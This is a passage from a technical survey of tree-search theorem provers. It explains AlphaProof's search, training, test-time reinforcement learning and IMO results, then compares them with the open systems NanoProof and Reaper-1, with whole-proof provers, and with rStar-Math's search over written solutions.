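Suppose one split leaves two subgoals that need five tactics each, and another leaves two that need nine and one. Adding up the tactics would rate the splits equally, but AlphaProof's rule counts only the longest branch, so their values are −5 and −9. Hubert and colleagues point out that this encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. A weakness of the rule is that shortening any other branch does not improve a split's value.

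The search favours the subgoal that seems hardest, because work on the others is wasted if that one has no proof. An exploration bonus makes the search return to the easier subgoals occasionally. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar rule in the company Harmonic's Lean prover.

### Six tactics at a time

When the search expands a Lean state, the policy samples six tactics, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the rest become new branches.

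The limit of six samples restricts which proofs the search can find. In the ten-step proof, the policy picks the right tactic with probability 0.1 at each step, so six samples include it with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If the search draws one set of six at each state, the tree can contain the whole proof with probability 0.47¹⁰, or about one in 2,000. This is far better than the one in ten billion chance for a single complete attempt, though the value function still has to pick out the right path among up to 60 million.

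If training raises the probability of the right tactic to 0.3, six samples include it 88% of the time, and the whole proof can appear in 29% of searches. So even with a perfect value function, the search would depend heavily on the policy.

Progressive sampling relaxes the limit at states that the search visits often. The policy samples another six tactics when

n ≤ 0.01 · N^0.6

where n is the number of batches it has already sampled at the state and N is the number of visits. At these settings, a second batch arrives after about 2,150 visits, a third after 6,800 and a fourth after 13,400. The largest searches in the main training run have 16,000 simulations, so only states near the root can get all four. With 24 samples, the chance of including the right tactic rises from 47% to 92%.

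### A nearly flat prior and a single search

AlphaProof chooses among the sampled tactics with PUCT, but raises each prior to the power 1/200. If the policy gives one tactic a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, and both have been visited equally often, the first gets an exploration bonus only 3% larger. The policy therefore influences the search almost entirely through the tactics it samples.

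One argument for a flat prior is that probable tactics are already more likely to be sampled, and PUCT would otherwise favour them a second time. *Aristotle* argues against relying on the probability of a piece of text because the same tactic can often be written in several ways, and each version receives only part of the total probability. Harmonic's prover instead uses each tactic's frequency among its samples.

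The value function therefore does most of the steering. If it predicts that T more tactics are needed, PUCT uses the score

Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

The score is 1 for a proof that needs one more tactic, 0.91 for ten and 0.61 for fifty. For an untried tactic, the search adds 32 to the network's estimate of the number of tactics needed from the current state, so an estimate of ten gives a score of 0.66. The exploration constant starts at about 0.002 and reaches 0.69 only after 3,200 visits, so the search tends to follow a promising line for some distance early on and spread out later.

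AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent can reply, then search again from the new position. A theorem prover has no opponent, and Lean can return to any saved state, so AlphaProof builds one tree for each attempt and never commits to a tactic. A bad first tactic therefore wastes only the simulations run below it. The search stops when it finds a proof or a disproof, or when it runs out of simulations.

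AlphaProof's Lean environment uses temporary axioms to separate subgoals and to search for disproofs. These axioms would be unsafe in a finished proof, so the standard Lean program rechecks every result from the beginning, and a further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### From one million problems to 80 million statements

Self-play in Go always starts from the same empty board. A theorem prover needs a new starting point for every problem, and people have formalised only a tiny share of the problems available in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues built their translator, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, in three stages:

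1. Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand, and for about 50 of them also wrote out their reasoning.
2. Gemini used these examples to write similar reasoning for the other translations. This gave about 7,000 training examples.
3. The trained model translated problems for which an expert translation already existed. A short AlphaProof search then tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Each success became a new training example, and the collection grew to about 70,000.

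In the third stage, the prover helped train the translator that supplied its problems. The finished translator produced an average of about 80 formal versions of each source problem. For problems that require an answer, such as "find all n", it also inserted a plausible answer into the statement.

Lean experts checked one translation each of 50 IMO problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. They judged 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. At this level of difficulty, many statements in the training set probably differ in meaning from the original problems.

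A wrong translation can still be useful for training. For example, if it leaves out the condition that n is positive, the statement may be false at n = 0, and the policy learns valid tactics from disproving it. Accuracy matters much more when the goal is to solve a particular problem, so experts formalised the test problems by hand.

### Which problems to attempt

A scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, assigns problems to the machines that run the searches. Half of the tasks are to prove a statement and half to disprove it. A statement and its negation can't both be provable, so roughly half of the attempts at an undecided statement are bound to fail. But without disproofs, the scheduler would have no way to distinguish false statements from hard true ones, and would keep using computation on the false ones.

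The scheduler chooses problems according to their record:

| Record so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, attempted only a few times, or solved only sometimes | 1 |
| Still unsolved after eight attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved in 12 consecutive attempts | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

These weights favour the problems the network can learn most from, much like the Sokoban curriculum of Feng and colleagues. A problem that remains unsolved keeps a tenth of the full weight, so a later, stronger network will try it again.

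The first search for a problem has a budget of 250 simulations, and each recent failure raises the next budget by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000. The budget is about 880 simulations after eight failures and would reach the cap after 27. Most of the computation can therefore go to short searches on many problems, with long searches reserved for problems that short ones have failed to solve.

### Learning only from finished proofs

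AlphaProof trains on the states and tactics in the proofs and disproofs it has found. The policy learns to predict the tactic used in each state, and the value function learns to predict how many tactics remained. About 90% of each training batch comes from AlphaProof's recent results, and the rest comes from human proofs in mathlib. AlphaProof does not train on failed searches, even those with 16,000 simulations.

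AlphaProof trains its policy to put all its probability on the tactic used in the finished proof, regardless of how the search distributed its visits. AlphaZero instead trains its policy to match the visit counts from every search, whether or not AlphaZero wins the game.

Visit counts would probably work badly for AlphaProof. AlphaZero runs a new search for every move, so each position it trains on has hundreds of visits. AlphaProof's single tree has many states with only a few visits each, and with a nearly flat prior, those visits would largely reflect exploration. Experiments by Lample and colleagues are consistent with this, since training on visited goals gave much worse results than training on the shortest proofs.

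The reward affects the policy indirectly, through the search, and doesn't appear in the policy's training loss. The value function predicts the number of remaining tactics and steers the search towards short proofs. The policy then learns to imitate what the search finds.

Discarding failures also means that the value function trains only on goals with known proofs, so it learns how long a proof is but gets no examples of dead ends. Harmonic trains its value function on proved goals and on nearby goals that its search disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. This adds examples of dead ends, but some of the unproved goals may be provable, a problem Lample and colleagues also encountered.

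### Costs and results

Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days over the project. The main training run took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. That averages only about 86 seconds of one chip's time for each of the 80 million statements. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

The AlphaProof team tested the system on three sets of problems. The main one contains 258 past IMO problems and leaves out pure geometry, because mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions. The second contains 189 problems that they reserved for testing from PutnamBench, a public collection of formalised Putnam problems. The third is a version of miniF2F in which they had corrected wrongly formalised statements.

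| Search budget per problem | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench test set | miniF2F test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% |

For comparison, HyperTree Proof Search had scored 41.0% on the test half of the original miniF2F. The published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 language model for Lean, covered 5.3% of the same PutnamBench problems.

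The larger budget in the table is 360 times the smaller one. On the IMO problems, it raised the solve rate by 10.5 percentage points (about 27 problems), or a little over one point per doubling of the budget.

The test problems are old, so the network's general pretraining may have included informal discussions of them. Hubert and colleagues filtered the translation data to remove documents that resembled the test problems, and the training data contained no formal proofs of them. The 2024 IMO, discussed below, was a cleaner test because its problems were new.

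### Less search for the same result

If distillation works, a later network should need less search to solve the same problems. Hubert and colleagues tested this on the past IMO problems, using networks saved at different points in the main training run and a range of search budgets. The final network solved about 30% of the problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier networks didn't reach that level even with far more simulations.

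This is stronger evidence than a higher score at a single budget. If training had only ranked the search's existing options better, an earlier network should eventually have caught up when given enough simulations. It would not catch up if its policy hardly ever sampled the tactics the proofs needed. The comparison covers the policy and value function together, so it can't separate their contributions.

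### Test-time reinforcement learning

If a problem remains unsolved after a long search, AlphaProof has no proof of it to learn from. Test-time reinforcement learning instead generates variants of the problem, some of them easier, and trains AlphaProof on those it can solve.

The four-number inequality shows how a variant might help. A simpler version, made up here for illustration, keeps only two numbers with a ≥ b > 0 and a + b = 1, and asks for a proof that

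(a + 2b) · aᵃ bᵇ < 1

The weighted AM-GM inequality gives aᵃbᵇ ≤ a² + b², which leaves a simple polynomial inequality to prove. AlphaProof's proof of the full problem uses the same two steps, so a policy that has learned them on two numbers is more likely to sample them for four.

AlphaProof creates and uses the variants as follows:

1. Gemini proposes variants, guided by a collection of 791 examples. It may simplify or generalise the problem, suggest a lemma, look for an analogy, or break the problem into parts.
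2. A separate program changes the assumptions and goals systematically.
3. Lean checks that each variant is a well-formed statement. It doesn't have to be true.
4. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, serve as starting points for more. This continues for up to 15 rounds and gives hundreds of thousands of variants per problem.
5. A copy of the trained network then goes through the usual loop of search and training on the variants and the original problem.

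The loop stops working on a problem once it has proved the original version. The search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures instead of 27.

Jason Rute, a co-author of an earlier study of Lean provers, discussed AlphaProof's method on a Lean community (2024) forum three days after DeepMind announced the system. Rute knew of only one earlier paper, on a system called TacticZero, that had used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem. Rute also suggested that training lets separate searches on a problem share what they find. In an ordinary search, a useful trick found in one branch doesn't help the other branches, but once the network has trained on that trick, every later search can use it.

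### What the extra training buys

The table compares test-time reinforcement learning with plain search. The last column is a rough calculation, for the 258 IMO problems, of the additional computation per additional problem solved, compared with the row above.

| Method | Compute per problem | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench test set | TPU-days per additional IMO problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% | – |
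| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% | 5 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% | 490 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% | 10,000 |

The 50 TPU-day budget is 100 times the 12-hour search budget, and the 500 TPU-day budget is 1,000 times as large. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems took about 129,000 TPU-days in total, more than the main training run.

Hubert and colleagues conclude that test-time training goes beyond what search alone can do. Their table doesn't establish this, because it compares test-time training with much smaller searches. If plain search kept gaining at the same rate each time compute doubled, it would solve about 52% of the IMO problems and 48% of the Putnam problems with 50 TPU-days, compared with 53.9% and 45.5% for test-time training. With 500 TPU-days, it would solve about 56% and 53%, compared with 58.3% and 56.1%. This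 projection may be too high, since the gains from search could level off, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on how well a search of that size would perform.

Test-time training improved on search by more in algebra than in number theory. In algebra, 360 times more search raised the score on IMO problems from 44.8% to 53.1%, and 50 TPU-days of test-time training raised it to 67.9%. In number theory, more search raised the score from 38.6% to 61.3%, and the same amount of test-time training raised it to 70.3%.

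Some of the gain may also have come from learning across problems. In these tests, AlphaProof trained on variants of many target problems in the same run, so what it learned from one problem's variants could have helped it solve another.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, where they trained an open language model on one problem at a time. In one experiment, the model had to write the fastest possible program for a particular calculation on a graphics processor. Each version of the method had the same number of attempts, about 25,600. The search used a rule similar to PUCT to choose which earlier program to improve next.

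| Method | Running time of the best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Search without training | 2,061 |
| Search and training | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Search and training together beat the best human program. Search alone stopped well short of it, and training alone did almost nothing. This is only one task, and the budgets were equal in number of attempts, so training used additional computation. Still, the result supports the idea that learning from a search can achieve more than continuing the search.

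Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't need variants, because their problems have graded scores. A slow program still earns some reward, and a slightly faster one earns more. For AlphaProof, variants of different difficulty take the place of the graded score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method also costs far less, at around $500 for a typical run.

Harmonic's prover gets easier problems by writing an informal proof, dividing it into lemmas and translating each lemma into Lean. If a round of attempts doesn't solve the main problem, the prover trains on the searches from that round, including those for the lemmas, and tries again. Harmonic reports that this method solved difficult problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same amount of search, but doesn't give a success rate. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists an extension of the Lean prover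 Kimina-Prover as another system that uses test-time reinforcement learning.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also produced correct versions of problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

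Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 6, for example, asked for the smallest number c such that, for every function f of a certain kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. A proof in Lean requires a specific claim, so Gemini generated 500 possible answers for each of the four, and the correct one was always among them.

AlphaProof then tried to disprove each candidate with a search of up to ten minutes. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. AlphaProof eventually proved that the answer to problem 6 is 2.

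Each of the three proofs took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had the formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Two expert judges gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. That was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved problem 6.

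AlphaProof's result showed that the loop could solve new problems at this level, and that the three successes depended on training during the contest as well as before it. AlphaProof did not work under contest conditions, since the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Later systems have done much better. Harmonic's prover, which has more than 200 billion parameters, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with machine-checked proofs. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also solved five, with proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026, a language model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score (HotNews.ro, 2026, *Premieră*).

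### The weakness in combinatorics

The two problems that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024 were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. The past IMO problems show the same weakness:

| Compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
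| 50 TPU-days of test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days of test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Poor translations may partly explain AlphaProof's difficulty with combinatorics. In the experts' check of 50 IMO problems, the translator correctly formalised 81.3% of the algebra problems and 76.9% of the number theory problems, but only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof therefore probably trained on fewer statements that captured what makes a combinatorics problem difficult. Experts also failed for a whole day when they first tried to formalise problem 5 of the 2024 contest.

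Facts that are obvious from a picture can also take a lot of work to prove in Lean. One 2025 problem concerned lines through points in a triangular grid. People typically solve it using the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is awkward to state and prove formally. Harmonic's prover instead found an algebraic argument about permutations.

AlphaProof solved only about five more of the 77 combinatorics problems when its computation increased from 12 TPU-hours of search to 500 TPU-days of test-time training. Test-time training has the same lack of successes as ordinary reinforcement learning if the network can't solve the variants either, or if the variants leave out the idea that the original problem needs.

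## NanoProof and Reaper-1: what small open systems reveal

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code or training data, and most academic groups couldn't afford to repeat its training. Outside researchers therefore can't remove its parts one at a time to see which matter. Two open systems use the same design at a far smaller scale. Kripner and Straka published NanoProof in October 2026, and *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presented Reaper-1 in November. Both run MCTS on an AND–OR tree, sample six tactics at a time, keep the prior almost flat and train the policy on finished proofs.

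### NanoProof: the loop from scratch

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof's 1-billion-parameter network from scratch, first on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib. Preparing these steps was a large part of the work. People write Lean proofs compactly, with tactics nested inside other tactics, but a search needs small, separate steps. The researchers' tool split the proofs into 92,927 trees and ran each one in Lean to confirm that it still worked. About 9.5% of mathlib's tactic proofs failed this test, so the dataset excludes them.

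The reinforcement learning used about 97,000 machine-translated statements and only 64 simulations per search. It took 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. The scheduler resembles AlphaProof's, but it also gives low priority to any theorem with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists. Three separate runs scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation half of miniF2F with 256 simulations. On the test half, the final model scored 50.8% with 16 attempts of 512 simulations each.

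The table compares NanoProof with three closed systems of the same type. Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues trained ABEL, a successor to HyperTree Proof Search, on only a few hundred examples. The table uses the score that Wang and colleagues list for ABEL.

| System | Compute relative to NanoProof | miniF2F test half |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 1 | 50.8% (pass@16) |
| ABEL | 7 | 41.3% (pass@32) |
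| HyperTree Proof Search | 90 | 41.0% (pass@64) |
| AlphaProof, main reinforcement learning only | 17,000 | 96.3% (2 TPU-minutes per problem) |

Kripner and Straka estimated compute by multiplying hardware time by peak speed, so the ratios are rough. They also give a total ratio of 63,000 for AlphaProof, which includes 500 TPU-days of test-time training for each of the 244 test problems. AlphaProof reached 96.3% without this training. NanoProof's total leaves out the compute used to translate its training statements, because another group had already translated them.

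### Detours, loops and duplicates

A successful search often leaves useless tactics in its proof, and a policy trained on the proof learns to produce them. NanoProof therefore tries deleting each tactic except the last in a branch. If the rest still proves the theorem, it keeps the deletion and starts again. One proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) shrank from 30 tactics to three. In a typical run, this procedure shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

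Kripner and Straka did not measure how much the shorter proofs improved training, but other results suggest they help. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports that a prover improved after training on shortened proofs, and Lample and colleagues got better results from the shortest proofs than from all proofs.

NanoProof also rejects tactics that lead back to a goal already on the current path. For example, Lean lets a prover rewrite a + b as b + a and then rewrite it back, which achieves nothing. In a typical run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led to such loops.

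Duplicate tactics also waste samples. At 32% of the nodes, at least two of the six sampled tactics were identical. NanoProof uses the Gumbel-Top-k trick to limit how many of the six can begin with the same token, which raised the validation score by 2.0 percentage points with 16 simulations. It is the only one of these additions the researchers tested by switching it off.

Both small systems also sample a second batch of tactics much sooner than AlphaProof. Under the progressive sampling formula, a state gets its second batch after about 46 visits in NanoProof and 150 in Reaper-1, compared with 2,150 in AlphaProof. With AlphaProof's setting, a search of 512 simulations would never sample beyond the first six tactics at any state.

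### Twelve invalid proofs

At first, the interface between NanoProof and Lean ran tactics without using the kernel to check what each one added to the proof term. Tactics sometimes build faulty terms that only the kernel rejects, so Lample and colleagues had called the kernel after every tactic. Without that check, NanoProof's search found invalid proofs of 12 problems in the validation half of miniF2F, enough to inflate the score by up to 4.9 points.

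One of these problems is to prove that if σ is an invertible function with σ(x) = 5x − 12, and σ(x + 1) = σ⁻¹(x), then x = 47/24. The statement is true, but the four-tactic proof left a hole that the interface did not detect. Lean rejects the same proof in an ordinary file.

A later version of the interface checks the entire proof term after every tactic. This stopped it from accepting invalid proofs but made it reject some valid proofs that split into branches. The interface doesn't pass the progress in one branch to the other, so the whole term always seems to have a hole and fails the check even when both branches are complete. Kripner and Straka instead check only the piece that each tactic adds. If every piece fits its hole, the assembled proof is correct. The total checking time also grows linearly with the proof's length instead of quadratically. They then recheck every finished proof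 as ordinary Lean code.

A Lean proof can compile without containing the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and still depend on the axiom behind that placeholder. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found such proofs in the output of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model that writes complete Lean proofs. With 32 attempts per PutnamBench problem, an audit of the axioms removed four successes from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search. AlphaProof's final check would reject these proofs because it allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

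Errors of this kind do more damage in expert iteration than in a benchmark, because the policy trains on any invalid proof the verifier accepts and becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

### Reaper-1: a better start and larger searches

Reaper-1 has 1.7 billion parameters and starts from Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with general pretraining. A separate model, the retriever, picks eight mathlib theorems that might be useful in the current state. The retriever is larger than Reaper-1 itself, with 8 billion parameters.

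After training on Lean code and human proofs, Reaper-1 went through five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems. The search budget doubled with each stage, from 512 simulations to 8,192. The first four stages each covered all the problems once. For the fifth, after progress had slowed, Wang and colleagues went through the problems in small batches, ran eight searches per problem, and in the later batches kept only the two proofs of each theorem that required the least computation. The reinforcement learning took 60 days of computation on one A100.

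With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 191 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, up from 134. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 19.16% to 45.27% by the end of the fourth stage. The miniF2F figures are the cleaner measure of learning because every version of the model had the same 8,192 simulations per attempt.

Reinforcement learning raised the number of problems solved more than extra attempts did. With eight attempts, the model solved 134 problems before reinforcement learning and 191 after it. Increasing the attempts to 32 without reinforcement learning raised the total only to 152. This agrees with earlier comparisons of learning and additional search by Polu and colleagues and by Lample and colleagues.

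The starting point mattered as well. Reaper-1 solved 54.9% of the test problems with eight attempts before any reinforcement learning, slightly more than NanoProof solved with 16 attempts after all its training. But Reaper-1's searches in this test were 16 times larger than NanoProof's, so pretraining and the retriever can't account for all of its advantage.

### Where more search stops helping

Wang and colleagues tested the final model with five search budgets, at 32 attempts per problem:

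| Simulations per attempt | Problems solved out of 244 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 188 |
| 1,024 | 191 |
| 2,048 | 194 |
| 4,096 | 194 |
| 8,192 | 195 |

With sixteen times more search, Reaper-1 solved seven more problems and levelled off at 79.9%. Its policy probably rarely samples the tactics that the remaining problems need, so searching longer mostly means trying more of the wrong ones. The benchmark isn't the limit, since AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version.

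The problems that Reaper-1 solves need little search. To compare versions of the model fairly, Wang and colleagues looked at the 151 problems that it solved at all three points they compared, which were before reinforcement learning, after stage four and after stage five. By stage four, the median proof had two tactics and the median search tree had three nodes. On at least half of these problems, then, the proof came from a few lucky samples, and the tree search contributed little. The saturation may therefore be specific to this benchmark and this policy. AlphaProof's solve rate on past IMO problems was still rising at much larger budgets.

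### Switching off the value function

When Wang and colleagues set every value prediction to zero in the finished system, it still solved 193 problems, down from 195, even though with a nearly flat prior the value function should guide most of the search, as in AlphaProof. On those 193 problems, the proofs averaged 17.4 tactics without the predictions and 16.5 with them.

So the finished policy can find nearly all of these proofs without a value function. But it learned from proofs that value-guided searches found over five stages. The value function may have led those searches to proofs they would otherwise have missed, and the policy would retain what it learned from them after the value function was removed. Testing whether training needs a value function would require repeating the training without one.

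Lample and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their Equations environment, where training without a value function lowered performance by 12.5 percentage points. Equations differs greatly from Lean, but this drop is much larger than Reaper-1's loss of two problems.

The value function also had little opportunity to help in this test. Each problem had 32 attempts, at a search budget where searching further barely helped, and many of the solved problems needed only two or three nodes. The value function might make more difference with a single small search, or on problems that need long proofs.

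Reaper-1's value function shortened the proofs but hardly increased the number of problems solved. This may be partly because, like AlphaProof's, it is trained without examples of dead ends.

Changing the retriever had a larger effect. Reaper-1 solved 185 problems when one of Lean's rule-based selectors replaced the retriever, and 165 with another. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the model for either selector, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar suggestions.

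*BFS-Prover* (2025) uses no value function and ranks states by the policy's log probability. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether such a search can also beat MCTS when a system has a trained value function and searches subgoals separately.

### Fewer tactics, longer tactics

Reaper-1's reward, like AlphaProof's, subtracts one unit per tactic, however much the tactic does. A prover can combine many commands into one Lean tactic. For example, the search counts `cases n <;> simp` as one step, even though it splits a goal into the case where n is zero and the case where it isn't, then runs `simp` on both.

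The table shows how the model changed. The rows on proofs and trees cover the 151 problems that all three versions solved. The other rows cover all 244 problems, with 32 attempts each.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 152 | 191 | 195 |
| Tactics per proof (mean) | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Nodes in a successful search tree (mean) | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
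| Commands per tactic in the proofs (mean) | 1.38 | 1.38 | 2.80 |
| Tactics run in Lean | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Total running time of those tactics | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

(One table in the paper gives the first tree size as 2.368, but the appendix and the reported differences confirm that it is 2,368.)

The proofs really did get shorter up to stage four. Multiplying tactics per proof by commands per tactic gives about 30 commands per proof before reinforcement learning and 15 after stage four. Stage five halved the number of tactics again, but the total stayed at about 15 commands. By this rough measure, nearly all of the last improvement in proof length came from packing the same number of commands into fewer tactics.

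Between stages four and five, the number of tactics run in Lean fell by 67%, but their total running time fell by only 25%. The final model ran about a quarter as many tactics as the model before reinforcement learning but used 15% more Lean time, because the average tactic took nearly 0.5 seconds, up from about 0.1 seconds.

The count still reflects real differences between proofs. Wang and colleagues compare two proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers. The stage-four proof repeatedly rearranges the same algebra and starts a second induction. The stage-five proof is much shorter and more direct, though it also packs some commands together. In general, the later model more often introduces an intermediate claim and proves it within the same tactic.

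But packing gives up some of the advantage of searching step by step. Lean accepts or rejects a packed tactic as a whole, so if one command is bad, the good ones are rejected too. If a tactic has three commands and each works with probability 0.7, the whole tactic works only about 34% of the time. Lean accepted 61% of the tactics that the stage-four model proposed and 35% after stage five. In the extreme case, a packed tactic is a complete proof attempt that only gets a pass-or-fail result at the end, which is what search was meant to avoid.

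A different penalty could discourage packing. Wang and colleagues suggest basing it on generated tokens or execution time, which Lample and colleagues had already used to choose among Lean proofs. Limiting tactic length is a cruder option. NanoProof allows 24 tokens per tactic and Reaper-1 allows 1,024. NanoProof's limit rules out most packing, but also some useful tactics. For example, it would probably exclude the second line of AlphaProof's proof of the four-number inequality, which is about 110 characters long and consists mostly of hints for `nlinarith`.

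### Comparison with whole-proof models

Many recent provers reason at length in text, write a complete Lean proof and submit it to the checker, without using tree search. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one family of such models. The table gives results for 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Parameters | miniF2F test half | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper-1 (tree search) | 1.7 billion, plus 8 billion for the retriever | 79.9% | 21 of 660 |
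| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | 76.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 9 of 660 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 25 of 660 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | – |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 48 of 672 |

Reaper-1 beats the whole-proof model of the same size by 3.3 points, but that model is more than a year older. The lead also depends on the retriever, since Reaper-1 scored 75.8% with the better of the two rule-based selectors.

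An "attempt" means different things in these rows. For a whole-proof model, it is one piece of text, which averaged about 18,700 tokens for Pythagoras-Prover on PutnamBench. For Reaper-1, it is a search of up to 8,192 simulations, in which each expansion can propose six tactics. Reaper-1 actually ran about 770 tactics per attempt on miniF2F. At the median tactic length, that is about 68,000 characters, or roughly as much text as 18,700 tokens.

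The two kinds of prover distribute their effort very differently, which the average doesn't show. On the median problem, Reaper-1 ran only 257 tactics over all 32 attempts, and it used most of its budget on the hard problems. Its searches also need a lot of CPU time to run Lean. The full miniF2F test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 CPU cores.

The scores also depend on the test setup. Wang and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 as solving 25 PutnamBench problems, while Vamshi and Yang got 18 with the same model and number of attempts. Some models may also have learned a benchmark's wording. When Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F statements, every prover they tested scored lower, with drops of 2.9 to 4.8 points for the Pythagoras models and the larger Goedel model. They didn't test NanoProof or Reaper-1.

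Vamshi and Yang made a more controlled comparison by adding search to existing whole-proof models without retraining them. Their MCTS searches over proof plans in ordinary language, and the model writes complete Lean proofs for each plan. With 32 complete proofs per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 26 PutnamBench problems with search and 18 without. With 128 proofs, it solved 36 with search and 22 without. On miniF2F, the gain at 32 proofs was smaller, from 82.4% to 84.2%. Both methods wrote the same number of proofs per problem, but the search also used computation to propose and grade plans.

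## rStar-Math: tree search over written solution steps

A Lean prover can attempt only problems that someone has formalised, and most problems exist only in ordinary mathematical writing. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop of search and training to ordinary written solutions, using 747,000 problems with known answers and a policy with 7 billion parameters. Search is harder in ordinary writing because there is no fixed list of possible actions, the states are not exact, and only the final answer can be checked against the answer key.

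### Sentences as actions

An action is now a step of the solution, usually a sentence or a short passage. As with Lean tactics, the search considers only a few candidates sampled from the policy. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested TS-LLM, an early system of this kind, on puzzles about making 24 from four numbers. The share of puzzles solved by one version of the search rose from 43.8% with up to six candidates per step to 71.3% with 20 and 80.7% with 50.

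They also ran one round of expert iteration on grade-school word problems. Training on solutions from the search raised the model's accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. Training on correct solutions from ordinary sampling, with 100 samples per problem, raised it to 47.5%. Search added little here, probably because sampling already finds solutions to problems this easy.

### One idea in many wordings

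AlphaProof can merge two tactics that lead to the same Lean state. When steps are written in ordinary language, two branches can express the same idea in different words, and a standard search treats them as unrelated. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two branches make the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation. The search had visited one branch eight times, but it gave the other the large exploration bonus that a nearly untried idea would get.

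They prove for a simplified case that if every wrong idea comes in m wordings, separate visit counts waste m times as many trials in the long run. They instead use the model's internal representations to estimate how familiar a branch is, so that similar branches share counts. Using this method in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 points over standard MCTS for one model and by 4.37 points for another. Separate counts may be one reason why MCTS over text has often brought only modest gains, and why the company DeepSeek had difficulty improving a model with it.

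### Three ways to score a step

The simplest way to score a step is to complete the solution from there N times and take the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. This needs no human labels, but it takes a lot of compute. Eight completions from every step of a 16-step solution make 128. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses fewer completions to find the first mistake. It does a binary search, which tests the middle step and then continues in the half that contains the mistake. For 16 steps, this takes four tests, or 32 completions.

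M/N measures the policy's chance of success after a step, not whether the step is correct. If the policy reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight completions fail 43% of the time. A wrong step can also score well if later errors cancel it or the policy guesses the answer.

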